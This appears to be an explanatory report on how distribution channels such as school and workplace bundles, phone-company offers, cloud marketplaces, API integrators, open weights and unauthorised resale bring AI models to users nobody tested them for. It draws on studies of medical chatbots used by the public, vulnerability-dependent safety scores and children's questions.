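# When AI Systems Reach Users They Were Not Designed For: Bundles, Resellers and API Products

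## What does it mean for an AI system to have intended users?

A plush bunny listed for children aged three and up connected to chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13 (Verghese, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, Fairplay, 2026). Fairplay, a child-advocacy group, says Amazon has since removed some AI toys from its website (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026).

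The intended users of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a diagnostic tool, are the people its developer has in mind when choosing training data, writing tests and drafting instructions. They are one part of the system's intended use, which also includes the purposes and settings for which the developer offers it. (European law has a related term, "intended purpose", with its own definition.) When other companies buy access to the system, build it into their products and sell those products, the final user may be someone the developer never considered.

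### The parties in the chain

A hypothetical homework helper for secondary schools involves three companies. The developer trains a general language model and is the first to offer it to others. Its terms allow anyone aged 13 or over to use the model. A reseller sells access to a model or product it did not build. Here, the reseller is a cloud marketplace that lists the model beside a dozen others and handles the billing. A small education company buys access there and becomes the integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. An integrator usually does this through an API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers.

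The integrator writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before a pupil's first message, telling it to explain the method without giving the answer and to stay on school subjects. It adds a cartoon owl and sells the result for pupils aged 14 to 18. A school district signs the contract and installs the helper on its tablets, which makes the district the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The end user is whoever interacts with it, such as a 15-year-old stuck on a quadratic equation.

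Real chains are messier, and one organisation often fills several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider chain that includes the chip and cloud companies that the developer relies on, the suppliers of training data, and intermediaries that fine-tune or monitor models and typically never deal with an end user.

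The names of these roles also vary between documents, which matters when reading a contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act separates providers of general-purpose models from providers of AI systems and from deployers. Under the Act, the education company would normally count as a system provider. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" to mean the company that adapts a model for a specific use. Under that definition, the education company is the deployer and the school district is a user.

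### Three populations

The specified population is the users a developer says the system is for. For the model behind the homework helper, that is people aged 13 and over. The tested population is the users represented in the evaluations done before release, which in this example might have relied on adult testers and standard question sets in English. The reached population is the people who use the system. Here, that means the district's pupils and anyone else who picks up a tablet.

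Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, made a similar distinction between the "development population", on which builders train and test a model, and the "use population" it meets after release. They warned that the two may differ. Their framework has no separate category for what the developer promised. It should have its own name, because buyers usually read the promise and rarely see the test data.

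In the homework example, the developer offers the model to people from 13 up but tests it on adults, so the mismatch exists before anyone has sold anything. This need not be the result of carelessness, since adults are easier to recruit, minors need a parent's consent, and ready-made question sets cost little. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (2024), a literature review, lists participants' availability and recruitment resources among the factors that determine which user groups researchers select. It also reports that testing with the actual target users is not widely practised and that tests often involve only AI experts. Another review, *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), describes systems that researchers tested on a different or more general group than the target users, in one case on students instead of patients. Both reviews predate today's leading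 models, so they are better evidence that this substitution happens than of how often it happens now.

Even a careful sample can leave a group almost untested. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model is likely to be less robust for a minority making up 5% of the true population, even if the developer samples everyone in exact proportion. Testing has a similar problem. If 5% of pupils have dyslexia and the integrator checks 200 conversations drawn in proportion, about ten will come from dyslexic pupils. If the helper fails these pupils one time in ten, the chance that all ten conversations go well is 0.9 to the tenth power, or roughly 35%, in which case the integrator would miss the problem.

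Distribution creates another gap, between the people a system is specified for and the people it reaches. The district lets pupils take their tablets home, and a pupil's nine-year-old sister starts typing her fractions into the helper every evening. She is below both the developer's minimum age of 13 and the integrator's range of 14 to 18.

The tested population can also differ from the population reached when every user is someone the developer promised to serve. Suppose many of the district's pupils speak another language at home and switch between that language and the school's as they type. They are all the right age and nobody has broken the terms of use, but the tests included no one who writes as they do. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a dataset that represents Boston well but may not represent Indianapolis. Tests can also cover people outside the specified population. A developer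 that expects children to get in might test the system with childlike questions, which would include users like the nine-year-old and might leave her better protected in that respect than her brother.

The question a tester asks determines which of these gaps a test can reveal. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) distinguishes evaluating a model for the people who use it today from evaluating it for a wider, future population. A pilot in one school shows how well the helper works for its current users, but the district's decision to roll it out to ten more schools depends on how well it would work for the users there.

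An age limit in the terms does little to specify a system's intended users, because a system may be open to people it was not designed for. OpenAI's terms admitted teenagers from 13, but the company launched a version of ChatGPT designed for them in August 2026. By then teenagers were already using the chatbot for schoolwork, everyday questions and companionship, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys, says the models inside AI toys are designed for adults, in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

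### What an assumption about users can concern

An assumption about users is something that must be true of them for the system to work as its builders expect. Age gets the most attention, but the homework helper depends on several other assumptions.

| The assumption concerns | What the helper's builders took for granted | A user for whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Pupils are 14 to 18 | A nine-year-old on her brother's tablet |
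| Expertise | Pupils have had the lesson and can spot a wrong step | A pupil who missed a term and copies the wrong step |
| Language | Pupils write standard English | A new arrival who mixes two languages |
| Health | A question about calories is a biology question | A pupil with an eating disorder |
| Setting | A classroom during the day | A bedroom at two in the morning before an exam |
| A supervising professional | A teacher looks at the work afterwards | A pupil studying alone in the holidays |

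The supervising professional is easy to overlook, because nothing in the system's behaviour shows that anyone is missing. Some false alarms are acceptable in a tool that flags possible tumours for a radiologist, who will dismiss them. A patient who gets the same output at home has no way to do that. Assumptions about who will use a system, and in what setting, also tend to fail together. The nine-year-old is too young, hasn't had the lesson, is not in a classroom and has no teacher checking her work.

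Some assumptions about an AI system's users are written down in terms of service, product pages, age labels, contracts or technical documentation. For example, a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cites OpenAI's published statement that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and that parents and educators should be careful about exposing children to it. A buyer can read such a statement, dispute it and check whether a product is consistent with it.

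Other assumptions about users are built into the test data and the interface, unstated and perhaps unnoticed. A text box works only for someone who can read and type. A warning in small grey letters under the answer helps only those who read that far down. If every question in a test set comes from an adult who spells correctly and says exactly what they want to know, the score measures the system's performance only for such adults, regardless of how the product is advertised.

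In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how a safety score can depend on an unwritten assumption about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. Another model then scored each answer twice for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person described in a profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high levels of vulnerability. When the scoring model had the profile, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

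The researchers conclude that without a profile, the evaluation falls back on an implicit "average user" whom no one had chosen or described. The exact size of the drop should be treated with caution, as the researchers acknowledge, because the scorer was itself a language model and they did not check its ratings against a large set of human ones. They put more trust in the direction of the effect, which held for all three models and both subjects.

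### Unexpected users, unexpected uses and people affected

The nine-year-old who asks for help with fractions is an unexpected user, although her question is one the helper was expected to get. Her 15-year-old brother is an expected user, but he puts the helper to an unexpected use when he asks how many painkillers he can safely take. Writers on AI often group these two cases together. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), for example, applies the term "use-case bias" to models that people reuse or scale up beyond the intended "domain or population".

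The two are worth separating because they call for different remedies. The integrator can address the painkiller question, at least partly, with a system prompt that limits the helper to school subjects and has it send medical questions elsewhere. That instruction doesn't help the sister, because her question is on topic. The answer's vocabulary or length may not suit her, or it may rely on a teacher who isn't there. Suresh and Guttag draw a similar distinction. Representation and evaluation bias arise when the data or the tests leave out part of the use population. Deployment bias arises when people use or interpret a system in inappropriate ways, as when a judge reads a criminal risk score in a way its designers never modelled.

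Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. A pupil who poses as a teacher to get the answer key knows the rule and is trying to get round it, so safeguards have to hold up when the pupil rephrases the request and tries again. The nine-year-old isn't trying to get round a rule and may not know that one exists. A supplier that treats her as a rule-breaker will respond with stricter terms of service, which she will not read.

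The nine-year-old is also a foreseeable user, meaning someone outside the specified population whom a reasonable supplier would expect to use the product. Families share tablets, and younger children want what older ones have. How much a supplier can foresee depends on its place in the supply chain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that with a system built for one task, the possible harms are known or at least foreseeable to both the developer and the deployer, who often create it together. General-purpose AI involves more roles, and the boundaries between them are less clear. The model's developer may have no particular reason to think about this nine-year-old, but the education company has good reason to, because it chose to sell to schools that send tablets home.

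Finally, some people never use the system but are affected by its results. Suppose a hospital runs a model that scores patients by how likely they are to deteriorate overnight. The hospital is the deployer and the nurse who reads the score is the end user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls someone in the patient's position the "recipient", who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it. The patient can't rephrase the question or decide to stop using the tool, and may not know it exists.

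This complicates the idea of a tested population. A chatbot's answer normally has to fit the needs of the person typing. With the hospital model, testers have to check separately whether nurses read the score correctly and whether it is accurate for different kinds of patients. Good results with one group are not evidence of good results with the other. Users also can't reliably speak for the people affected. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024) found that welfare claimants, about 20% of a representative US sample, were much less willing than others to accept AI in decisions about benefits, and that non-claimants could misjudge what claimants wanted.

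### Why "general-purpose" does not mean "tested for everyone"

Many of the models distributed through these chains are labelled "general-purpose". The term refers to the range of tasks a model can perform, but it is easily misread as "suitable for anybody". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. A model that can write code, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis meets this definition even if nobody has checked how it does any of these things for a nine-year-old.

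A broad purpose makes it harder to choose which population to test. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the obvious group to sample is patients who have chest X-rays. A general model has no such group, so the tested population tends to be whoever happens to appear in existing benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues report that those benchmarks are heavily skewed towards English. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Newer models may well have narrowed that difference, but a developer that tests only in English on American topics would not find out whether its model had.

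The label also obscures the difference between a model and a system. Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Such systems may also include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. An integrator that builds on a model through an API may get the model without the other components of the developer's own app. Tests of that app, even thorough ones with a wide range of people, are then tests of a different product from the homework helper.

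A general model may still work for people its developer left out of the tests. Training on very large and varied data gives these models abilities that no one planned for, so the nine-year-old may get a good explanation of fractions. But the education company can't infer that from the word "general-purpose" and would have to test the helper with children her age.

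## How do bundles, resellers and API products change who uses a model?

Someone who signs up for a chatbot on its developer's website has chosen it, had a chance to read its terms and, usually, stated an age. Many people get AI through another distribution channel (the commercial route from developer to end user) and skip some or all of those steps. A school or a phone company may make the choice for them. The homework helper passed through a cloud marketplace, an education company and a school district. Each of them influenced who would use the model next without having to look at the developer's tests first.

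### Workplace and school bundles

Schools and employers often get AI as one feature of a software suite that includes email and word processing. The institution signs a single contract with the supplier, and an administrator manages everyone's accounts. The supplier decides whether each new feature is on or off by default, and that setting applies to every licensed user until the administrator changes it.

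Google Classroom shows how a default can change who uses a chatbot. Google says that more than 150 million students and teachers use the platform. Gemini in Classroom, which adds Google's chatbot to the platform, was originally on by default only for users whose institution had marked them as 18 or over (Google, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*). Google (2026) announced on 4 August that it would extend the feature to students of all ages from 10 August, again on by default.

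The change affected only schools whose administrators had already allowed students to use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool. *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the change by describing it as covering all students. Google had also told schools, in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age*, that Gemini was off for teenagers until an administrator turned it on. But the administrators who turned it on had approved other products, and that approval now put a chatbot next to pupils' assignments.

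Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that schools had no chance to do the vetting they usually do before pupils receive a new online service. Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But a high-school principal in Ohio learned of the change from a news story. Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that the policy "defaults to adoption, rather than permission". In January, Torney's team had reported that Gemini answered a kindergartner and a high-school senior in much the same way on subjects such as emotional support.

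Other suppliers, by contrast, restrict pupils' access. According to Jiang, Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school pupils, and an administrator can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. Anthropic limits its classroom product to teachers.

On 3 November Google reversed its policy. It announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for school pupils until administrators turn them on (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). The new settings will start in the United States and then apply worldwide. *Google will let schools turn off AI* (Bhatia, 2026) dates them to 2027, while *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Google had not yet set a date. The August default presumably stands until the new settings take effect.

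Google Search is on the list because schools can't remove the AI from it. Google's education chief told the news site Chalkbeat that districts that don't want generated answers have to turn Search off altogether.

Age settings also depend on the administrator's records. In a school, Google restricts some services for every user whom the administrator has not marked as an adult. In a university, it leaves those services unrestricted unless the administrator identifies a user as under 18. If nobody updates the records, a new schoolteacher gets a restricted service and a 17-year-old university student gets an unrestricted one.

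Suites can also include models from several developers. By default, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software, uses OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on its own servers. At first, administrators had to opt in to use Anthropic's models. In January 2026 Microsoft turned them on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the European Union, the neighbouring EFTA countries and the United Kingdom, and did not offer them in its government clouds. A separate setting covers only Excel, PowerPoint and Word. In those European countries, Microsoft has it on by default for organisations whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026, so administrators there have two settings to check.

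In July 2026 Microsoft added models that OpenAI runs on its own servers. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting for these models was off on 9 July and would turn on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator selected "No users" within those 15 days. Berry (2026) confirms that the models were on for eligible commercial customers from 24 July.

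The regional differences in these defaults depend on where the data goes and which security certificates a model has, not on who the users are. A bank's analysts and a clinic's receptionists get the same default if both organisations are ordinary commercial customers in the same region.

The customer's contract is with Microsoft, whose terms now apply instead of the Anthropic terms that governed the earlier opt-in. Employees may see a label when Claude, Anthropic's model, is answering. But because their employer has no agreement with Anthropic, it can't check one to see who the intended users are, and Anthropic can't use one to ask who the employees are. The assumption most likely to fail in this channel is that someone considered these users before they got the feature.

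### Consumer bundles

Phone companies have bundled AI on a larger scale. In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine. That October, Google and Reliance, which owns the operator Jio, announced 18 free months of Google AI Pro, a plan that includes Google's more capable Gemini models. Jio, which had about 500 million subscribers, began with customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G tariffs and soon opened the offer to other ages on those tariffs.

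The subscriber numbers are upper limits on the number of users, because not everyone was eligible and many who were will never have activated the offer. The operator signs the deal with the developer and determines who qualifies through its tariff rules. Each customer then logs in and accepts the developer's terms, so the developer can learn more about individual users here than in most other channels. But it learns about the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. For example, a father may register a phone and activate the subscription, then give the phone to his daughter.

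Users may also write in languages that a model's developer doesn't officially support. When Google launched its Gemini app in India in 2024, the app supported English and nine Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, out of the 22 listed in India's constitution. Models can often answer in unsupported languages, but a customer who writes in Santali has little reason to think that anyone tested the answers. A free offer also attracts people who were not looking for an AI tool and may not know that it can make things up.

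At this scale, even a small percentage of users is a large number of people. Suppose a bundle has 100 million accounts, each with one user, and 1% of those users are outside the specified population. That is a million people. If the system gives a seriously harmful answer to one in 10,000 of them in a year, it harms 100 people. A start-up with 20,000 customers and the same 1% has only 200 such users, few enough for its staff to phone each one. A developer that looks only at the percentage would treat the two cases alike.

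### Cloud marketplaces

In a cloud marketplace the buyer, usually a company with its own programmers, signs with the cloud company and decides who the end users will be. This can take a model far from its developer's own customers, as examples in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which traced ties between AI organisations through public documents, show. One entry describes OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud, whose owner sells the competing Gemini models. Another describes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A language model wrote these entries from news articles and company pages, and each describes the relationship as it stood when its source was published.

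What a developer learns about how its model is used depends partly on who operates the model. GPT-5.6, for example, is available in Copilot in two forms, one on OpenAI's servers and one on Microsoft's. Requests to the OpenAI-hosted version pass through OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI may not know who typed the requests to either version.

A developer that sells a model without the safeguards of its own app is relying on the buyer to add some and test the result, but buyers tend to lack the expertise. A large bank may have a department for this, while a small education company may have two programmers and little time before launch.

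Marketplaces also put competing models side by side, which should make it easy for an integrator to switch models while its end users stay the same. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that applications that depend on one model's quirks can be costly to move. So an integrator may stay with the same developer even after finding that another model suits its users better.

### Products built on an API

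The integrator of an API product signs with the developer or a marketplace, writes the system prompt and chooses a market. The developer may ask what the product is for, but the integrator's customers then decide who uses it, as with the AI toys sold for three-year-olds.

Chains with several integrators are harder to follow. In August 2026 IBM announced it was building OpenAI's models into IBM Consulting Advantage, its platform for delivering consulting services. A client that commissions a customer-service tool from IBM may then be two contracts away from OpenAI, and the client's own customers are a step further. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* also lists a partnership called Claudeforce, in which companies use Claude to work with data in Salesforce's business software.

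The homework helper could easily become part of such a chain. Suppose the education company licenses it to a textbook publisher, which adds it to digital workbooks for children aged nine to eleven. The publisher writes its own instructions asking for shorter sentences, and these are added to the education company's prompt for 14- to 18-year-olds. The developer's customer is still the education company, and the only change the developer can see may be an increase in requests. The education company's description of its users was accurate when it signed up but is now out of date, and the publisher may never have seen it.

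Hopkins and colleagues note that chains like this often have little documentation of what depends on what. The companies that deal directly with users add their own layers, such as prompts and "safe-mode settings", which can make a model more suitable for a particular audience. This is a good argument for API products, because the publisher knows more about ten-year-olds than the model's developer does. But that knowledge helps only if the publisher tests the combined product with ten-year-olds, since neither of the other companies has done so.

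### When the users stay and the system changes

A mismatch can also arise when the audience stays the same. The best-known example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, formerly offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Psychologists designed it to deliver a fixed prevention programme by choosing from replies that people had written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, those who used the chatbot became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

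Cass, the company that hosted Tessa, upgraded its platform in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended weekly weigh-ins and a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Dieters commonly get such advice, but it is dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took the chatbot down. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it.

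The trial had tested an earlier version of Tessa with the right population. Because neither the name nor the audience had changed, nothing prompted another test. Tessa predates today's models, so its advice is poor evidence of what they would answer, but the same sequence of events could still occur. When Microsoft added OpenAI-operated models to Copilot, if a customer's administrator missed the notice, the same employees had new models about two weeks later.

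### Downloadable weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. The person who downloads the weights accepts a licence, but other people who use the model may not have to agree to any terms. The widely used Apache 2.0 and MIT licences set no conditions about the age or occupation of end users. Some developers write stricter licences that list prohibited uses, but they can't enforce them by closing a user's account, because users don't need one to run the model.

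A developer may see how often people download its model from a public platform, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. One download can serve a single hobbyist or every patient of a hospital group. Others then modify the model and publish their own versions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. By the third adaptation, the documentation may no longer include a warning that came with the original model.

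The assumption that safeguards and corrections stay with the model tends to fail. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters or train the model further in ways that weaken its refusals. If the developer later finds that the model gives poor answers to children, it can publish a better version but can't withdraw copies of the old one.

The same fact is an advantage for a careful deployer. Unlike NEDA, a hospital that runs its own copy knows the model will stay the same until the hospital changes it, so its tests remain valid for longer.

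### Unauthorised resale

Developers exclude some countries for legal, security or commercial reasons. Unauthorised resellers open accounts where the service is available and pass on requests from customers elsewhere. The developer's contract is with the reseller, who often gave false information to get it, and the end users have at most an agreement with the reseller. The reseller finds those users through advertising, while the developer sees a single busy account in its records.

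Many of these users are presumably students or programmers, rather than attackers, who want a tool that people in a neighbouring country can buy. They are still outside the specified population, so assumptions about their language, the law that applies to them and the emergency number a safety message should give can all fail at once. They also cannot confirm which model they are paying for, and a reseller can substitute a cheaper one. The developer's terms offer them little protection, since the developer closes such accounts when it finds them.

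### How concentrated the supply is

If many products depend on a few models, a developer's mistaken assumption about users can recur in all those products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, provides the broadest data on these dependencies so far. The researchers started with 36 model developers, ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. Most of the analysis covers only the 4,520 organisations that appeared at least three times.

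The best-connected 10% of companies accounted for about 80% of the ties between companies. For ties concerning models, which linked 1,204 companies, the best-connected 10% accounted for about 85%. The study also computed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the ties. The index for models was 0.036, the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares of all the ties.

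The study also counted "two-hop descendants", the organisations two links downstream. Google had 1,019, Anthropic 924 and OpenAI 852, counting only links in which one organisation supplies another. The US military and federal agencies were among the organisations furthest downstream in the supply of models.

The researchers conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join. Two of their measures, the share of the top 10% and the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), support this from the end of 2023 onwards. The third is harder to reconcile with this conclusion because the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index also rose. On its own, that rise would mean that the ties were becoming more evenly spread.

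These counts include only publicly reported ties, and a tie to a two-person firm counts as much as one to a phone company with hundreds of millions of customers. The searches were in English and focused on large developers. The extraction seems fairly reliable. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status and four had sources the researchers could no longer check.

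The study shows that many organisations depend on a few suppliers, but it doesn't show how many people use each model or who they are. Its figures do suggest that corrections would have the widest effect if the developers of popular models made them. If a popular model handles children's questions badly, an integrator can fix only its own product, while the developer can improve the answers in hundreds of products at once.

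The channels differ in who could notice a mismatch and who could act on it.

| Channel | Who signs | Who chooses the end users | What the developer learns | Assumption that tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace or school bundle | The institution, with the suite's supplier | An administrator, or the supplier's default | Account and age records if it owns the suite; otherwise mainly who the supplier is | Somebody considered these users before the feature went on |
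| Consumer bundle | The phone company, with the developer; customers accept terms on activation | The phone company, through its tariff rules | Details of each account holder | The account holder is the user and writes in a supported language |
| Cloud marketplace | The buyer, with the cloud company | The buyer | Varies with who operates the model; seldom the end users | The buyer has the expertise to add safeguards and test them |
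| API product | The integrator, with the developer or a marketplace; later integrators with one another | The last integrator and its customers | The first integrator's account and stated purpose | The first integrator's description of its users still holds |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody, beyond accepting a licence | Whoever runs a copy | Download counts at most | Safeguards and corrections stay with the model |
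| Unauthorised resale | The reseller, often with false information | The reseller | The reseller's account | Users live where the developer offers the service |

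## How much do accuracy and safety change when the users change?

A product can start to fail more often without any change to its software, because different people have started using it. To get its overall failure rate, multiply each group's share of the users by the failure rate in that group, then add up the results:

overall failure rate = (share of group A × failure rate in A) + (share of group B × failure rate in B) + …

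Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives a bad answer to 1% of adults' questions and 20% of children's. If only adults use it, the overall rate is 1%. If children ask 5% of the questions, the rate rises to 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%). Out of 100,000 questions, children would ask 5,000 but get 1,000 of the 1,950 bad answers. A developer that tracks only the overall rate would see that about 98% of answers are good, but not that one in five answers to children is bad.

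If failure rates are measured per question, they must be weighted by each group's share of questions rather than its share of users. If each child asks twice as many questions as an adult, children account for nearly 10% of the questions and the overall failure rate is about 2.8%.

The distribution channel largely determines each group's share of users, and developers often can't observe those shares. Researchers have concentrated on the other half of the formula, how well a system works for a particular group. Their results show how much performance can vary between groups, but not how often any product fails for its actual users.

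### Members of the public with a medical question

The most direct test compares a model's performance on its own with its performance when ordinary people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Each participant read one or two scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

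Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
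|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group, without the study's models | Significantly more often than the public with models | No significant difference from the public with models |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model. The models had the relevant knowledge, so the researchers read the conversations to find out where it failed to reach people's answers.

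Some of the loss came from what people told the model. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the models' scores when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers studied closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added any more symptoms. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the ["preformulation gap"] and cites a 1975 study of how much an interview contributes.

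*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in that study, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Accuracy fell further after the models had answered, because participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were correct. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

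The trial is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear of a real illness, and the conditions were mostly common ones. The models date from 2024, so 34.5% is not an estimate of how people would do with a current one. The result about testing methods is likely to stay relevant for longer. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The simulated patients did better than real people and their results varied much less, so they didn't reliably predict which scenarios would cause trouble.

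People with medical training may benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, the group with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for the group without. The tasks differed from those of Bean and colleagues, so the contrast cannot be attributed to training alone. Expertise also does not guarantee a large benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model by itself.

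### The same answer for different people

In the British trial, the users affected what the model was told. Kempermann and colleagues instead kept the model's answer the same and changed only the person it was for. The safety score fell from 5 out of 7 for a generic user to 3 for a highly vulnerable one.

Each profile contained 14 facts about a person, such as income and debts. The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, estimated how likely the advice was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and checked whether the answer included adequate safeguards. For people of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell by about one point when the judge had the profile, while the score for financial advice hardly fell.

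Real users often mention some of their circumstances, which could let a model adjust its advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They used two rankings to choose the facts. Professionals ranked them by importance for safe advice, and regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The two rankings were similar. On health topics, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts, so it made little difference which one the researchers used.

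When the question included five facts about the user, the score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. One likely reason is that the model had only five of the 14 facts given to the informed judge. The test also ended after one answer, so the model could not ask about the rest. It did not include the memory features that some chatbots use to learn about a user over time.

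The researchers used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each topic, which is another reason for caution about the size of these gaps. A two-point drop also can't go into the failure-rate formula, because nobody knows how many more people would come to harm at a score of 3 than at a score of 5.

### Children

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, measured how much a model's answers improve when it has reason to think it is talking to a child. Their benchmark, KIDBench, contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on topics from bullying to self-harm. One example is whether it is okay to lie if it makes someone happy. The researchers put each question to 13 models in three ways:

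- with no sign that a child was asking
- with an implied cue, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing
- with no cue in the question, but a system prompt giving the child's age as 7 to 11.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support. Without a cue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implied cues raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98.

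Without a cue, the models had no indication that the user was a child, but the judge still applied a standard for children. An answer can therefore score low and still be perfectly good for an adult. The most common fault, in 88% of these answers, was a mismatch with the child's stage of development. The standard for children is still the relevant one for a product that reaches children without any signal to the model, because those children get the same answers as adults.

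Some faults were more serious than difficult vocabulary. Of 65 answers to children whom a parent or relative might be harming, about a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. Implied cues reduced most kinds of fault, but the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%.

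The researchers also translated the questions without cues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower than in the other three languages, with large drops for several of the smaller models. Hindi scores did not differ significantly from English scores overall, and some stronger models did as well in Urdu as in English or better. A developer therefore can't tell from a good result in English whether a model will do well or badly in another language.

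Arif and colleagues also ran conversations of five questions and answers, with a model playing the child. Quality tended to fall as the conversation went on, by up to 0.96 points from the first answer for the worst-affected model. Stating the child's age raised the scores throughout but did not significantly slow the decline. Scores fell mostly because blanket refusals increased and the answers became less warm, rather than because harmful content increased.

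These results depend on one automated judge, and the researchers did not calibrate its scores against those of human experts. The simulated children are another weakness, because simulated patients poorly predicted how real people behaved in the British trial. Three human reviewers rated 70% of a sample of the simulated questions as clearly childlike, which is some evidence that the wording was realistic but does not show how a real child would react to the answers.

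### What an integrator can fix by describing the user

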